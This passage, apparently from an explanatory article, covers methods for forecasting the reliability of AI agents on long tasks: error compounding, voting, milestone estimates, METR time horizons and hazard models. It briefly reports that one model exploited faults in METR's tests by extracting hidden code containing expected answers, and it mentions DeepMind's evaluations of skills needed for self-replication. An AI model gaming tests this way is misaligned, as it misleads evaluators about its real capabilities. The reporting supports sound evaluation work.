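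The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. With one word per turn, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that got each turn right 99% of the time would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones with similar first-turn accuracy, so testing only the first turn would have missed most of the benefit of scale.

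Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a value and adding two numbers separately, models did each almost perfectly, even over many turns. Accuracy fell slowly when models had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. How hard it is to keep track depends on the calculation, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter that only went up by 1 at each step.

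To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so a longer context by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest it arises because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in seven open models on hard science questions, where more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated mistakes already in the prompt.

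Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or because the program deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started afresh each time. Asking other models to write out their working did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this works only for tasks that do not depend on older information.

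Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could complete in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, these results would mean about one mistake in 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 9,800 for GPT-5, so both models would score nearly 100% on an ordinary test of single steps.

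Self-conditioning can make the product rule too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the task and on how the forecaster measures the steps. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 90% afterwards. If a task requires all 100 steps to be right, the chance of success is 37%. The product rule gives the same figure from the 99% rate, because the task has already failed by the time accuracy drops. But a forecaster who measured each step's accuracy over complete runs, including those that had already gone wrong, would multiply lower rates and predict about 1%. If the task allows up to three mistakes, the chance of success is 50%, but a forecaster who used the 99% rate and treated mistakes as independent would predict 98%.

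Agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) are usually in the second position, because they can often recover from a few errors. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks. An agent's mistake may also have effects outside the text, such as a deleted file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing a mistake from the agent's record does harm if those effects remain.

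### Voting, checking and retrying

Suppose a model gets a step right 90% of the time. A program runs the step three times, independently, and accepts the answer that at least two attempts agree on. All three attempts are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The program therefore gets the step right 97.2% of the time, and the chance of getting ten such steps right rises from 35% to 75%.

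Majority voting over repeated attempts helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, and if its mistakes vary between attempts. If a step has only two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent attempts is right only 35% of the time. If the attempts always fail together, voting changes nothing. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy on their running totals only slightly.

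Retrying works better than voting if a program can reliably recognize a wrong result. A single retry raises the reliability of a step from 90% to 99%, and success over ten steps to 90%. Models also repair some mistakes without such a program. *MASIF* (2026) classified about 3,000 errors at individual steps in multi-agent systems. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error corrected it immediately or on the next turn, and in another 14.3% it worked around the error. A forecast based on the per-step error rate would count all of these as failures.

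### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that had to write out the whole solution at once had usually failed beyond five or six disks. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves and doesn't correct its mistakes has about a 1 in 10^456 chance of solving 20 disks perfectly.

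The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. No call included the working from earlier calls, so the model had no history of mistakes to imitate. The program collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

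If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, which is the worst case, the vote on one step succeeds with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The product rule still applies to the voted steps, so the chance of completing s steps is this expression raised to the power s. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and a million-step solution has no errors 99.9% of the time.

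The expected cost is approximately

cost = a × s × k/(2p − 1)

where a is the cost of one call. For a fixed chance of overall success, k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the cost grows as s ln s. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 95% chance of success needs k = 2 for a thousand steps and k = 3 for a million. Small steps matter because if one call handles m steps, its votes have to agree on all of them, which makes the cost grow roughly as 1/p^(m−1). At 99% reliability, the formula makes calls of 1,000 steps over 10,000 times as expensive overall as calls of one step.

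The full run contained no errors. In an earlier trial, two independent runs on the same 10,000 moves had no mistakes in common, so the assumption of independent votes was nearly correct. Exceptions included one move that took 18 rounds of voting.

This result does not show that models can complete any million-step task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they leave open whether all important problems can be divided this way. Barak's objection applies here too. In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide multiplication problems into steps themselves. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication has well-known methods that a model can draw on.

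Knowing how to divide a task into steps is also not always enough. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They too gave the models the strategy. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with one call per move, with voting added, and with a method that looks several moves ahead.

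| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The success rate with voting swings between nearly 100% and zero, so a forecast based on the number of moves would be useless. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same mistake, so voting selected that mistake. Different models had trouble with different moves. The lookahead method keeps a move if the first votes all agree. Otherwise, the model plans eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, and the program counts each plan's choice for the disputed move as a vote. Planning ahead can reveal that a move leads to trouble later, which the model cannot detect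 when it is given each move in isolation.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

The best-known use of the product rule is an argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

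Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and a model cannot recover from an error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the constant error rate. They divide the tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and n − k easy ones, so that

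P = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that the error rate on the rest approaches zero as context accumulates. But if these key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the probability of success still falls exponentially with length, and for a given average error rate it falls slightly faster than if errors were spread evenly. The argument therefore holds only if the number of key tokens also grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

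*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the argument does not require it. If the chance of leaving the set of correct answers is at least e at every token, whatever came before, the chance that an n-token answer is correct is at most (1 − e)^n. Dependence between errors helps only if it pushes the error rate below any such fixed level, at least on some questions or at later tokens.

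The weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. It is true by definition if a single wrong statement makes an answer incorrect. But if only the final result matters, a model can write a wrong line, correct it and still succeed. One defence of LeCun's view is that a mistake makes the text unlike the training data, and the model is unreliable on such text. A reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

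LeCun's slide cites Dziri and colleagues, but their own mathematics shows how much recovery could matter. They consider a repeated calculation in which a correct intermediate result becomes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one becomes right again with probability at most c. As the number of steps grows, their upper limit on the chance that the current result is right approaches

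c/(c + ε)

Without recovery, the chance of being right falls towards zero as the calculation gets longer. If the model makes an error at 1% of steps (ε) and corrects a wrong result 5% of the time at each step (c), that chance levels off at 83%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c would be tiny because they were thinking of lucky accidents, such as a wrong number that happens to lead to the right answer. This assumption is reasonable only for a model that never checks its work.

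The million-step solution is also evidence against the claim that only a major redesign could help. GPT-4.1 mini writes one token after another, like the models LeCun criticized, and Meyerson and colleagues added only a program that divided the task, filtered the answers and counted votes. Better models also delay the decline in success. At one mistake in 9,800 steps, the rate implied by GPT-5's running totals, success falls below 50% only after about 6,800 steps. Miranda proposes testing whether success at different lengths follows (1 − e)^n or a model with recovery, for systems in which a program checks the output, but has not yet reported results.

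## Estimating an agent's success on a long task from its parts

An agent repairing a large program may take hundreds of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. Many sequences of actions would work, so a forecaster has no single reference answer to score. The agent also chooses the order of its work, sees the results of its mistakes and can often undo them. A forecast that multiplies success rates on the parts of such a task therefore depends on all five premises.

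### The milestone method

Google DeepMind used this approach in its tests for dangerous capabilities, which Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Some of the tasks tested skills that a model would need to spread copies of itself. Because success on such tasks can be too rare to measure directly, the testers split each task into milestones that an agent had to reach in a fixed order. They started the agent from a prepared state with the earlier milestones already complete, measured how often it reached the next one, and multiplied the results:

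P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

Here P(M2 | M1) is the chance of reaching the second milestone once the first is complete. Each rate is conditional on reaching the earlier milestones, so the formula does not require failures to be independent. It does require every solution to pass through all the milestones in order. The prepared states must also resemble those the agent would reach by itself.

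The method needs far fewer runs than repeating the whole task. Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent reaches each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 runs per milestone (400 in total), the standard error of the estimate is about 0.6 times the true rate. Matching that precision by repeating the whole task would take roughly 25,000 attempts.

But multiplying success probabilities across milestones can also make weak evidence look strong. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026). From each model's forty failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability that its chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700. Under similar assumptions, forty failures on the whole task would have given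 an upper limit of only about 1 in 12.

The calculation assumes that the tester's uncertainty about each milestone is independent of the others. If an agent that is better than expected at one milestone is also better at the rest, the limit is weaker. In the extreme case, where the four unknown rates rise and fall together, the limit from the same failures is about 1 in 150. The published limit also applies only to a single attempt. An agent with a success rate of 1 in 2,700 would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

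### Comparing milestone estimates with complete runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure directly. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the method. They ran GPT-3.5 on four of the tasks and GPT-4o on the other six, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone.

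They graded the complete runs by two rules. Under the strict rule, a run passed only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Under the other, only the final answer had to be right.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Passed strict grading | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program, then edit it again | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
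| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Time for a marathon runner to reach the Moon | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Programs for a number sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Find who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculations with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
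| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | | 44% | 46% | 58% |

The milestone estimates agreed well with strict grading, which counts a run as a success only if it passes every milestone as prescribed. All ten estimates were below the true rate of correct final answers, and for seven tasks that rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Strict grading alone lowers the average success rate from 58% to 46%, so most of the error comes from runs that got the right answer but missed a milestone. An agent might do this by taking another route or recovering from a wrong intermediate answer. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several faults.

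The number of milestones was a poor predictor of the size of the error. The estimate was almost exact for the doubling task, which had eight milestones, but 35 percentage points too low for the freon task, which had two. Where success was rarest, the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%. That rate is based on only three successes, but a thirtyfold underestimate would be serious in a test for a dangerous ability.

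Højmark and colleagues also started each stage from the agent's own successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. The experiment therefore did not test how much a human-written starting point changes an agent's later success.

When an agent could not reach a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help. The agent proposed several next actions, and the expert went down the list from the most probable and chose the first useful one. Choosing the ith action multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even choosing the first action halved the estimate, however easy the step was. For the doubling task, this method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, the result of eight halvings, although the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

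### METR's time horizon

Another approach uses the time a task takes a person as a rough measure of how much work it contains. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent, now usually six times per task, and fits the curve

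success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The agent itself may finish much faster. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon had been doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The longest horizon then was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that it could not do. METR (2026) had already enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours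 from 14 to 31. Even so, METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR added longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

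The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any one value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon also depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that the model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

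### The half-life model

A time horizon summarizes results on whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation based on their parts. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, and any failure ends the attempt, its success rate falls exponentially:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

In this model, the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is constant. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% horizon, T50, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom, since each additional T50 of task length halves the chance of success.

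The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting P to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives the 80% horizon:

T80 = T50 × ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 × T50

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord gives the measured values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for the two OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
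|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

Ord considered a ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But METR's paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The ratios were mostly below the prediction, so agents failed on short tasks more often than a half-life implies. However, these ratios depend partly on the formula METR chose for its fitted curve, because it calculated both horizons from that curve.

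Human results also didn't fit the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

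P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the fitted hazard falls as t increases. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

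The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's overall, and each fitted better for seven language models. But similar curves can disagree strongly about very short and very long tasks, as in this example of an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The values of κ and β make the last two curves equally steep at 50% success.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
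| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| METR's formula, β = 0.83 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 minutes | 24% |

Ord estimated that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the fitted Weibull curve than under METR's fitted curve. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would need many more very short tasks. So even a well-measured 50% horizon gives little evidence of whether an agent is reliable enough for work that allows one failure in a hundred.

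### Whether the hazard really falls

The hazard for a set of tasks can appear to fall with time even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works through any one of them. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of them and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 50% of three-hour tasks, 39% of six-hour tasks and 30% of twelve-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard for the whole set would give 50%, 25% and 6%. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group, as with the uneven difficulty described earlier.

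Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and any of METR's curves with β of 1 or less. Even a hazard that rises during every task can produce these curves, so more data of the same kind would not settle the question.

Repeated runs of the same task also test whether an agent's hazard is constant within a task. If it is, the chance that four independent runs all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long. This holds for each task and so for any mixture of tasks. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Within Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard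 rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggested.

Zhao's own analysis of METR's data gave mixed results. In the older collection, the evidence favoured a rising hazard for all five of the best models. In the newer one, it favoured a rising hazard for three of the five models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

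These conclusions also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a simple version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The same 24 steps formed either a whole task or the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before answering, got all 24 right in 87% of 800 runs of the short task and 72% of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop.

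An agent's success on short tasks can thus overestimate its success on the same work within a longer task. If the early parts of long tasks are harder, the hazard can also appear to rise in whole-task results when it does not. Zhao recommends that testers record whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and build some tasks whose opening steps match those of shorter tasks. No one has yet done this for METR's collection, so it is unknown whether the hazard rises or falls.

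### From more reliable steps to exponential growth

The half-life model could also explain why time horizons have grown exponentially. Under the product rule, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% increases that number from 69 to 138 and then 277, even though the second gain is half as many percentage points as the first. Ord points out that if the hazard rate halved every seven months, the time horizon at every success rate would double every seven months, which is consistent with the similar trends METR found at 50% and 80%.

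The horizon grows exponentially only if the error rate shrinks by the same factor in each period. If reliability instead rises by one percentage point per period, from 95% to 99%, the horizon goes from 14 steps to 17, 23, 34 and 69. That growth is faster than exponential, and the formula gives an infinite horizon at 100%.

The argument therefore depends on why errors should fall by a constant factor. A power law in compute would explain this if compute grew exponentially, but the usual exponents are too small. According to the scaling law for ordinary text, the avoidable part of the loss halves when compute increases a hundredfold. If step errors fell at that rate, a horizon that doubled every 207 days would require training compute to grow more than 3,000-fold a year, far more than any developer has achieved. Either errors on these tasks must have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary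 text, or something else must have lengthened the horizons.

An agent's horizon may grow because the agent recovers better from mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes, its 50% horizon is about 138 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, the horizon rises to about 690 steps at the same error rate. METR's researchers read records of failed runs for the 2025 paper and judged that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. They also saw improvements in reasoning, writing code and using tools. A step test that counts every first mistake as a failure would not measure the improvement in recovery.

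Steps may also fail because the agent lacks an ability, not by chance. Suppose an agent can always do 99% of the kinds of step that tasks require and can never do the other 1%. Longer tasks are more likely to include a step it can't do, so the agent's average success across tasks still falls exponentially with length, and halving the share of steps it can't do still doubles the horizon. But the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a given task, whereas chance failures would vary between attempts.

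Real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. Much of the growth in horizons may therefore come from agents becoming able to do tasks they had always failed, and we could not identify those tasks in advance from the average reliability of the agents' steps.

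Human time is not a good count of steps either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

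METR's long tasks also differ from those in the simplest version of the argument. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of an agent could share them. Its long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals new faults. Greater step reliability explains why longer sequences become feasible, but a forecast for this kind of work also has to account for difficulties that appear only when the parts are combined.

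### Success and the token budget

An agent's success also depends on how long it can keep working. Testers usually limit the tokens it can use, so it may fail only because it ran out of them. They have recently found that the overall success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of this limit. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this trend by examining individual tasks in two agent benchmarks.

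In one study, successful runs on the same task used similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore stays low until the budget approaches the amount the task usually needs, then rises along an S-shaped curve. This rise happens at different budgets for different tasks. If 100 tasks need typical budgets spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget within that range adds about 25 successes. Plotted against the logarithm of the budget, the total number of successes is nearly a straight line, even though the success rate on each task is not.

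The narrow spread also explains why one long run differs from many short ones. Suppose an agent typically needs 10 million tokens for a task, with a standard deviation between runs of a factor of two. A single run of 10 million tokens succeeds half the time. Ten separate runs of 1 million tokens use the same total, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.5%. If the standard deviation were a factor of ten, that chance would be 82%. A forecaster therefore cannot use the formula for repeated attempts to predict the result of a longer one.

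Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation used 5 runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 27 billion tokens. With Bayesian curve fits, they could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Such fits can save money when comparing models, and results from older models help somewhat in predicting newer ones. But new models also completed tasks that earlier models could not, and these were hard to predict. A straight line fitted to the total does not show which task an agent will complete next, and the total has to level off once the agent can do all the tasks or cannot do the rest at any budget.

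The slope also depends on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger inference budgets bring large gains on some benchmarks and small gains on others, and that gains vary with whether agents receive feedback and can resubmit. Newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. Forecasters who measure the same agents with different token limits can therefore get different success rates and trends.

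## Forecasting the scale at which a capability appears

Most of the forecasts described so far predict a future model's score from its size. A forecaster can also work backwards and estimate how large a model must be to reach a given score. For a task that small models fail completely, the forecaster needs to estimate both the onset, where scores begin to rise above chance, and the threshold scale for useful performance, such as 50% success. Reaching the threshold may take far more compute than reaching the onset.

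### Thresholds in loss

The onset of a capability is easier to see if researchers measure progress by loss instead of model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K and a set of Chinese exam questions), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose as loss fell further.

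The threshold remained under smoother scoring rules. The probability on the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score started improving earlier, but the weaker models still scored no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

If the threshold loss is η, the power law for loss gives the matching model size:

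N = N0 × (η − L0)^(−1/α)

L0 is the loss floor, and N0 and α describe how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Du and colleagues found η from models that had already crossed it, so the formula can convert a known threshold into a model size but cannot find a new threshold. They also warn that losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different ways of splitting it into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to other laboratories' models.

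The conversion from threshold to size gets less reliable as the threshold approaches the floor. Suppose α = 0.35 and the true floor is 0.02 higher than estimated. The required size is then 16% larger than forecast if the threshold is 0.4 above the estimated floor, and almost twice the forecast if it is 0.1 above.

### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate the onset before any model had reached it. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the onset to still weaker models. For each amount of data D, they described the scores by a flat line that bends upwards:

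score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score from guessing, and E(D) is the loss at which the line bends. They fitted the position of the bend with

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

and extrapolated D down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the predicted onset without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and used the two larger models to find the true onset. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the loss at the true onset, and all four were. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the compute of the first model past the onset with that of the most advanced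 checkpoint in the earliest successful fit.

| Test | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Predictions from still earlier checkpoints failed, some badly. On GSM8K, one prediction also failed narrowly between two that succeeded, so the ratio of 3.9 depends partly on luck.

When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, they calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take 4.6 times as many parameters. A successful forecast with an error of 0.1 in the loss could therefore be wrong about the model size by a factor of two or more, which is comparable to the increase in scale it covers. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

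The Llama 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of them, and the model with 70 billion solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the capability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and later Llama models used different training data.

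They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or brings out one the model already has. They also suspect fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. That would limit its use for the composite tasks whose thresholds are hardest to find.

Signs inside a model can also help forecast when a capability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a training run will produce induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. The forecasts gave a range of times for each run and passed a blind test whose conditions the researchers had fixed in advance. In 18 runs where the researchers deliberately blocked the ability, the method raised no false alarms, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. The method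 predicts when one simple ability will appear during training, so it does not give the model size at which a complex one will appear.

### Separating easy and hard questions

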